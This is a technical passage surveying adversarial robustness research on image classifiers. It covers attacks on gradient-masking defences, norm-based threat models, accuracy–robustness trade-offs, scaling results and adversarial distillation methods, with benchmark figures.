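The attack on thermometer encoding shows how BPDA works. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker sends the image through the real encoding to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if each digit changed gradually. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

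Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, under the threat model in each defence's own paper. For example, one defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over those choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

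The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for it. The second defence, cascade adversarial training, adds adversarial examples from an earlier network to one-step training. Its claimed robustness also held up, but was modest. It kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%.

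Combining adversarial training with an obfuscating defence did not improve robustness and could reduce it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The defenders had trained the network against a weaker attack designed for encoded images, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

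Gradient masking persisted after 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists later examples, including defences that use image generators to remove perturbations. These defences lose their apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attacker can do everything a one-step attacker can, so a worse result suggests that the search got stuck.
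- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Extra information should never hurt the attacker.
- **An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.** Such an attacker could replace the image entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not outperform a working gradient.
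- **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** The attacker could still use every smaller perturbation, and should find new ones too.

Several of the failures above show at least one of these signs. Transferred attacks beat white-box ones on the ImageNet network, and Square beat PGD on the unstable TRADES network. Catastrophic overfitting is different because iterative attacks do much better than FGSM. A tester will notice it only by running an iterative attack with enough steps, and three can be too few, as in Pan's result with PGD.

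Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, gave parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network, with the amount learned during adversarial training, and shows none of the five signs.

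They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, with and without the noise. Under 10-step PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noisy network was less robust than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred under PGD for every version of the defence they tried, at both budgets and with a second type of network.

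The checklist probably missed the noise because the noise weakens gradients without making them useless. More steps and larger budgets still help the attacker, and white-box attacks still beat black-box ones, but all the white-box results overstate robustness by a similar amount. Popovic and colleagues recommend testing any randomised defence with averaged gradients and warn that even this may not reveal every case.

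## What adversarial training does not cover and what it costs

Adversarial training protects a network only against perturbations in S, the set the defender chose, even if the training attack finds the worst one for every image. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images and multiplies the training time, and the best results depend on millions of extra training images.

### Boxes and balls

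An L∞ budget allows any change inside a box around the image, and an L2 budget allows any change inside a ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 (about 0.031) for the box and to 0.5 for the ball. In so many dimensions the two shapes have little in common:

- If only one value changes, the box ends at 0.031 and the ball at 0.5, which is 16 times as far.
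- If all values change equally, the box extends to a corner at an L2 distance of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. The ball still ends at 0.5, where each value has changed by only 0.009.

Each shape therefore contains changes that lie far outside the other. An L2 attacker can use the whole budget to change 100 values by 0.05 each, well over the limit of the box. Robustness throughout the box guarantees robustness to L2 changes only up to 0.031, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. The mismatch grows with image size. The corners of the box are 55 times as far from its centre as its sides are for CIFAR-10, and 388 times as far for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

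Training for robustness in one norm can even reduce robustness in another, as a comparison of two linear classifiers shows. The input has one strong value of 0.3 and 100 weak values of 0.1, and a positive score is correct. One classifier uses only the strong value, and the other adds up all 101 values. The table gives the smallest change that brings each score to zero.

| Classifier | Score | L∞ change needed | L2 change needed |
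|---|---|---|---|
| Strong value only | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of all values | 10.3 | 0.10 | 1.02 |

L∞ training favours the linear classifier that uses only the strong value, because no other linear classifier resists L∞ changes to this input better. But the sum is more than three times as robust to L2 changes, so a defender who cares about both norms has to compromise.

### Attacks outside the training set

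The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply once the L∞ budget passed the 0.3 used in training. PGD at first made the network look robust in L2, because the attack follows gradients and a pixel on the wrong side of one of the network's brightness thresholds provides none. Accuracy under PGD stayed fairly high even at an L2 budget of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse a person.

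Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, retested the network with a wider range of attacks, including some that need no gradients. They found that it was still highly vulnerable to L2 changes and less robust to L0 changes than an undefended network. The thresholds probably explain the L0 result, since they stop small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few.

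One response is to train against several kinds of perturbation at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried training on whichever attack raised the loss most for each image, and also on all the attacks together. Neither approach made a network as robust to each attack as a network trained against that attack alone. They also proved that some conflict between perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. Each extra attack also makes training longer because it adds its own steps.

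Other data show the same lack of transfer. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that retrain as malware changes over time. Training them against MalGuise, an attack that uses a tree search to find ways of disguising a malicious program, gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of the "model-threat pairing", not of the model alone. In a related study of image classifiers, Talluri tested ten networks from an L∞ leaderboard in the L1 and L2 norms as well, and reports that testing in several norms exposes worst-case failures that a single norm hides.

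Norms cannot describe every change that matters. A rotation or a new colour scheme can alter nearly every pixel by a large amount while leaving the object easy to recognise. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning (further training an existing network on attacked images) made ResNet-50 networks more robust to structural changes but not to colour changes. The full paper, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), covers rotated and altered geometric masks. Scale alone helped only slowly, as ten times as much training data cut the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average across the models studied, and a model ten times as large cut it by about 13.4%.

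Adversarial patches are another gap. A patch is a small area, such as a printed sticker, that the attacker can change completely, so the changes to its pixels easily exceed any small L∞ budget. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.08% to 29.78%, and adding noise to the picture made them more effective. Among the paper's patch detectors, VGG-16, an older convolutional design, did best on patches used in training, but a vision transformer did best on new ones.

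Accidental damage to images varies just as much. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) measured accuracy under 15 common kinds of corruption not included in training, at five levels of severity. A fully adversarially trained network scored 76.16% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about a tenth below its accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the corruptions cut accuracy by more than half, to 28.01%.

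### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about 8 points, and researchers disagree about whether a better method could avoid such a loss.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some tasks none could. They described an artificial task with two kinds of clue to the label, which is either +1 or −1. With some illustrative numbers, it works as follows:

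- One strong clue is also +1 or −1, and matches the label 95% of the time.
- Each of 10,000 weak clues is 0.03 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak clue barely predicts the label, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sign of the average then matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can move each weak clue's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so that the weak clues look as they would for the opposite label. This reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong clue. The defender can therefore use the weak clues and get 99.9% clean accuracy with almost no robust accuracy, or use the strong clue alone and get 95% clean and robust accuracy.

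No cleverer classifier escapes this. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier gets a share δ of clean inputs wrong, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

The proof is sound, so the dispute is about how closely photographs resemble the artificial task. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if the most accurate clues are ones that an attacker can reverse within the budget. People recognise most objects with or without a faint perturbation, which suggests that photographs contain better robust clues than the artificial task does.

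Wang and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to the training method. In the experiment behind RAAT, weakening the attack on images near the decision boundary did little harm, but weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. They argue that full-strength perturbations of the boundary images contain no pattern that the network can learn, so these perturbations act as noise and make the decision boundary needlessly complicated. If they are right, at least part of the lost accuracy is recoverable. *Generalist++* (2025) instead combines several learners trained on different tasks into one model, and reports that this model was also more accurate than its competitors on corrupted images.

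More recent results with TRADES also weaken the case that clean accuracy and robustness must conflict at today's accuracy levels. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images. Raising the stability weight β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, a higher β had increased robustness while lowering clean accuracy. The new result doesn't refute the theorem, but it suggests that these networks had not yet reached the point where every gain in clean accuracy reduces robustness.

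### VanillaBench and the size of the loss

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models, dating from 2018 to 2024, from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average compared with three kinds of ordinary model. The number of robust models in each comparison is in brackets.

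| Test | Best ordinary model of any design | Same or similar design | Exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 12.0 (98) | 7.6 (96) | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 7.7 (20) | 3.5 (20) | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 29.5 (38) | 17.5 (38) | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 17.9 (30) | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 (30) |

The comparison between networks of exactly the same design gives the closest estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because it removes differences between architectures. It is still not a controlled experiment, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so the training recipes differ. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test had extra training data, which probably makes the reduction look smaller. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared against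 older versions of the ordinary networks rather than those trained with an improved recipe, which may have the same effect.

The averages also count an early, weak model as much as a recent, strong one. On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has become fairly small for the best models. The ten most robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The smallest gap among all 98 models was 4.27 points, for a hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The best transformer from Wu and colleagues, which is not among the 98, has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, which narrows the gap to 3.74 points. The loss remains large on harder datasets, where the ten most robust models are 21.2 points below the best ordinary one on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points below on ImageNet.

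### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual, and it occurs even when PGD continues to find strong adversarial examples.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that simply stopping training near the peak matched most of the gains that researchers had claimed for newer training methods. The late-2020 leaderboard in *RobustBench: A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gave some support to this. The network from Rice and colleagues scored 53.42% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But it was also twice as wide as the other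 two, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference.

One explanation is that some training images are too hard for a given network to learn robustly. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each design. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 training images, while networks of a larger design failed consistently on only 1,559. Lee and Chung argue that these images eventually cause a network to memorise meaningless noise, which makes it less robust on new images.

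Another explanation is a shortage of data. Wang and colleagues use a simple statistical model, introduced by Schmidt and others, in which a single labelled example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for good robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. A dataset large enough for ordinary training may therefore be too small for adversarial training. The explanations are compatible, since a network with too few examples of a robust pattern may learn mostly noise.

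### Training time

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation needed for TRADES with ten PGD steps. Their unit is one forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch of images. In ordinary training, the backward pass that computes the gradients costs about two units, so each update takes three units in total. An adversarial update takes 27:

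- Each attack step takes one unit to run the network forward and one to compute the input gradient. The backward pass is cheaper here because it skips the gradients for the weights. Ten steps take 20 units.
- The network's prediction for the clean images, which the attack needs for comparison, takes one more.
- The final loss requires two forward passes, on the clean and the attacked images, and a backward pass through both that takes four units.

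Adversarial training with these settings therefore takes nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Counted the same way, plain PGD training with K steps takes 2K + 3 units. This is 5.7 times as much as ordinary training for the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 7.7 times as much for ten steps. These ratios count only arithmetic, and the running time also depends on the hardware and software.

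Adversarial training also takes extra memory for large pre-trained networks, because the defender has to store a gradient and some running statistics for every weight that changes. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reduces this by updating only some of the weights, but doing so lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 76.16% to 73.98%.

### More data and larger models

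Extra training images have helped a great deal. In late 2020, RobustBench listed two networks with the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained only on CIFAR-10's own images had 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.29% on clean images, while the one trained with extra data had 65.87% and 91.10%.

Most of the later gains were made with synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, which takes less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives somewhat higher accuracy.

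| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Even 20% synthetic data raised clean accuracy by 14 points and robust accuracy by almost 10. Some of this gain probably comes from avoiding overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained for a fixed 1,000 epochs and always tested the final network, which puts a network with only 50,000 training images at a disadvantage. Vision transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks, so the effect may be smaller for other designs.

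Bartoldson and colleagues studied scale more systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. The simplest form is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality images raise E, so a defender cannot fully compensate for poor synthetic data by generating more of it.

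The formulas implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on training it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. With more computation and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

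Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) achieved the best score in Bunzel's comparison, 75.28%, in *MeanSparse*. They modified the network that had scored 73.71% instead of training a new one. Just before each activation function, their method replaces any internal value close to its average with the average. This is meant to remove small variations that help an attacker more than they help the classifier. The following CIFAR-10 results are all for an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

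| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best RobustBench entry, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Part of the top score's gain of about 1.6 points could be gradient masking, because the output is constant where the method replaces a value with the average, so the gradient there is zero. AutoAttack's Square attack reduces this risk somewhat because it does not use gradients. The 74.97% from Wu and colleagues is the best of these results from training alone, and its clean accuracy is also the highest.

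Amini and colleagues also reached 44.78% on CIFAR-100, 62.12% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, and 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. These percentages are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ.

### A ceiling near 90%?

The formulas from Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with an unlimited network and unlimited perfect synthetic images. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates about a billionfold beyond the experiments, which covered one family of networks and one training recipe. This is good evidence that scaling up this recipe alone is impractical, but it doesn't show much about what other methods could achieve.

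Bartoldson and colleagues also examined whether the images could explain the ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

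They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the picture no longer fitted its original label. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had created a recognisable picture of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

Adversarial training assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout S. At 8/255, that assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a network could get a perfect score on the benchmark only by giving answers that people would reject.

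The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is less convincing. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and they got some of the unmodified images wrong. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not the participants, so the 90.46% figure does not measure human robust accuracy. Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall, because the network still misclassified about one in five of the images that remained valid.

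Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for these remaining errors. They altered random noise until a network assigned it to a particular class with more than 90% confidence, collected many such images, and estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that spreads in almost every direction fills much of the space of possible images, so any picture is likely to lie close to it, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach the wrong class.

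Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs. However, part of the correlation may reflect confidence rather than robustness. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident, so a 90% confidence threshold picks out a much more extreme set of images for a robust network.

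## Distilling robustness from an adversarially trained teacher

The most robust networks are among the largest. The WideResNet with which Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has about 366 million parameters, while MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, has about 2.3 million. Small networks gain less from adversarial training. Adversarial distillation is meant to make up for this by training a small student on the soft labels of a large, robust teacher.

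The defensive distillation of 2015 trained the teacher only on clean images and gave the student the same architecture. In adversarial distillation, the teacher has usually been adversarially trained, and the student trains on adversarial images newly generated against its current parameters. The student is usually much smaller than the teacher, because the aim is a robust model that runs on modest hardware.

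Soft labels from an ordinary teacher are not enough to make a student robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an ordinary ResNet-18 into a second ResNet-18 at a temperature of 30, using only clean images. The student classified 94.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under a 20-step PGD attack.

### The ARD loss

Goldblum and colleagues called their own method Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). Write t(x) for the teacher's probabilities on an image x and s(x) for the student's, both at temperature T. The teacher stays fixed, and training looks for the student parameters θ that solve

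min over θ of E[ α · T² · D( t(x), s(x + δ) ) + (1 − α) · L( s(x), y ) ]

The parts work as follows:

- **The perturbation δ** comes from a 10-step PGD attack on the student. The attack raises the student's cross-entropy loss on the correct hard label y, as in ordinary adversarial training.
- **D( t(x), s(x + δ) )** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked one. It is zero when the two agree.
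- **T²** stops this term from fading at high temperatures, as in the original distillation method of Hinton and colleagues.
- **L( s(x), y )** is the ordinary loss on the clean image and favours clean accuracy.
- **α** balances the two losses. Goldblum and colleagues usually set it to 1, which removes the clean loss altogether.

They used a temperature of 30 for CIFAR-10. This differs from the 2015 trick that masked gradients, in which the teacher also trained at the high temperature and so learned very large logits. Here the teacher trained in the usual way, so its logits have an ordinary size, and the student learns to copy them. Later methods often use T = 1.

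At T = 1 the first term is simply adversarial training with soft labels. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proved that the two losses differ only by a constant that the student cannot affect. The gradient for the student's logit of class i is

sᵢ(x + δ) − tᵢ(x)

Suppose the correct class is "cat". The teacher gives the clean photograph 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for deer, and the student gives the attacked version 30%, 60% and 10%. With a hard label, the gradients for the three classes would be −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. With the teacher's label, they are −0.3, 0.3 and 0. Both labels push the student from dog towards cat, but the soft label pushes less hard and stops once the student gives cat 60%. If the teacher gave cat 99.9%, the soft label would be almost the same as the hard one, and distillation would amount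 to plain adversarial training.

### Three changes to ARD

Later methods keep this structure and change either the attack or the labels.

| Method | Networks the attack uses | What the attack increases | Labels for the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Student | The student's loss on the hard label | The teacher's probabilities for the clean image |
| RSLAD | Student | The distance from the teacher's probabilities for the clean image | The teacher's probabilities for the clean image |
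| IAD | Student | The student's loss on the hard label | A mix of the teacher's and the student's own probabilities for the clean image |
| AdaAD | Student and teacher | The distance between their outputs on the same attacked image | The teacher's probabilities for the attacked image |

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao et al., 2021) introduced RSLAD, which removes hard labels everywhere, including from the attack and the loss on clean images. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, ARD scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. Adopting only RSLAD's attack raised this to 50.35%, adopting only its training loss raised it to 49.94%, and adopting both raised it to 51.49%.

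IAD addresses a problem described by Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*. As the student becomes more robust, attacks on it produce harder images, and the teacher misclassifies more of them because it never trained on them. In IAD, the student therefore mostly follows the teacher when the teacher gives the correct class a high probability on the attacked image. When that probability is low, the student relies more on its own prediction for the clean image, much as in TRADES.

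Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argued against using one fixed label for every point within the perturbation budget. Even a robust teacher's output varies a little from point to point, and a fixed label trains the student's output to vary less than the teacher's. Their method, AdaAD, searches for the point where the two models' outputs differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher there. Goldblum and colleagues had tried labelling attacked images with the teacher's output on those same images, but they kept ARD's attack, and both clean and robust accuracy fell, which suggests that the attack and the labels need to change together.

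AdaAD perturbs images to make the student and teacher disagree, which need not cause either model to misclassify them. This lets the defender train with a larger perturbation budget. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack, still tested at 8/255, rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, exceeding its teacher's 51.79%. At the larger budget, the other methods they tested fell below 40% under AutoAttack and below 60% on clean images.

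Training recipes vary so much between papers that only a comparison under one recipe says much about the methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, reran the main methods with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that scored 54.33% under AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
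|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no teacher | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.78% | 47.63% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 81.44% | 48.06% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

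Squeeze training trains a network on both harmful and helpful perturbations. Li, Liu and their co-authors used it to train the teacher, and their own method, CGARD, extends the idea to distillation. CGARD searches for one perturbation that worsens the student's prediction and another that leaves the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's output on both perturbed images.

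Distillation clearly helps the smaller network, where every distillation method beats every form of training without a teacher. For ResNet-18, ARD only ties with squeeze training. CGARD leads the next best method by only about half a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of that lead is due to chance.

### Where the robustness comes from

A distilled student's robustness could come from the teacher, the attacked images, or soft labels in general. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues allow a fairly clean comparison of these sources. All the students below are MobileNetV2 networks, the teachers are ResNet-18 networks, and the attack is 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

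| Teacher | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Robust | Clean | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust | Attacked | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| None (hard labels) | Attacked | 80.50% | 46.90% |

Most of the student's robustness comes from training on attacked images. A student trained on them becomes fairly robust even with an ordinary teacher, or with hard labels and no teacher. Compared with hard labels, a robust teacher improves robustness by 3.3 points, while an ordinary teacher reduces it.

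The student in the second row still reached a surprising 38.21% robust accuracy, most of its teacher's 44.46%, even though it was trained without attacked images. But the effect is fragile. When the teacher was a large WideResNet trained with TRADES, with 56.61% robust accuracy, a student distilled on clean images reached only 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%. Adding the hard-label loss with a weight of just 1% also lowered the original student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% lowered it to 9.65%.

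ARD worked in both cases where clean distillation failed, reaching 50.42% robust accuracy with the TRADES teacher and 27.64% on CIFAR-100. It took about 41 hours of training on one graphics card, the same as PGD training, while clean distillation took about five. A faster version of ARD, which uses each gradient computation to update both the attack and the network, also took about five hours. Its student reached 37.07% robust accuracy, much higher than the student from clean distillation.

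The softness of the labels explains only part of the benefit. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD on three kinds of soft label. Labels from a fixed formula that moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others gave 47.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training. Labels from an ordinary teacher gave 42.87%, and labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 43.92% with the formula's labels but only to 51.32% with the robust teacher's, so the robust teacher's labels also protected the student from robust overfitting.

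### Matching gradients and features

Some methods try to avoid the computation that attacks require by training the student on clean images to match the teacher's input gradients, or the signals in its internal layers, as well as its output probabilities. In principle this could work well, because two networks with the same output and gradient at an image agree everywhere within the perturbation budget if both are linear there.

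According to Lee and Chung, these methods train with less computation but lose some robustness. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) reports measurements that suggest why. For three robust teachers, the error of a linear approximation was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output after a random change of up to 8/255 per pixel. This error kept growing during ordinary training on clean images but stayed small during adversarial training and adversarial distillation. A student that sees only clean images may therefore match the teacher's gradient at those images and still behave quite differently from the teacher at the edge of the perturbation budget.

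Lee and colleagues also found that matching the gradients directly was ineffective even for adversarially trained students. Their method, IGDM, compares differences between outputs instead:

D( s(x + δ) − s(x − δ), t(x + δ) − t(x − δ) )

For a nearly linear network, f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) is about twice the gradient multiplied by δ. Matching the student's difference to the teacher's therefore aligns their gradients along the direction of the attack, and this term doesn't require computing the teacher's gradient. The defender adds the term to the loss of another method. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student, adding it raised ARD's accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.77% to 28.79%, and the best overall result from 28.06% to 30.32%.

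Adding the term to plain PGD training with hard labels gave 29.16%, which beat every method that used soft labels without the term. The teacher's response to a perturbation may therefore be at least as useful as its labels. But this method still requires attacked images during training, so the result does not show that gradients from clean images would be enough.

### Why the most robust teachers can be poor ones

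Zi and colleagues found that a more robust teacher produces a more robust student only up to a point. They distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18, and the student's robustness rose until the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10, then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that a very large teacher is too complex for a small student to imitate.

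In December 2025 Lee and Chung repeated the test with fifteen teachers from RobustBench, including the strongest. The table shows six of them, each used to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD. The last column is explained below.

| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Transferable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
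| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 267 | 70.69% | 47.38% | 36.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% | 36.9% |

The strongest teacher produced a student that was 8 points less robust than the student of a teacher 17 points weaker. The strongest teacher's student also did worse than a network trained using TRADES without a teacher, which scored 46.46%. Teacher size does not explain the pattern. A teacher with 36 million parameters produced the worst student in the table, one with 267 million produced the second best, and a teacher with the same architecture as the student produced a poor one.

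Lee and Chung looked instead at how each teacher reacts to attacks made on the student. Let δₛ be the perturbation that PGD finds for the student and δₜ the one it finds for the teacher. They call an image a transferable adversarial sample if

D( t(x + δₛ), t(x) ) ≥ D( t(x + δₛ), t(x + δₜ) )

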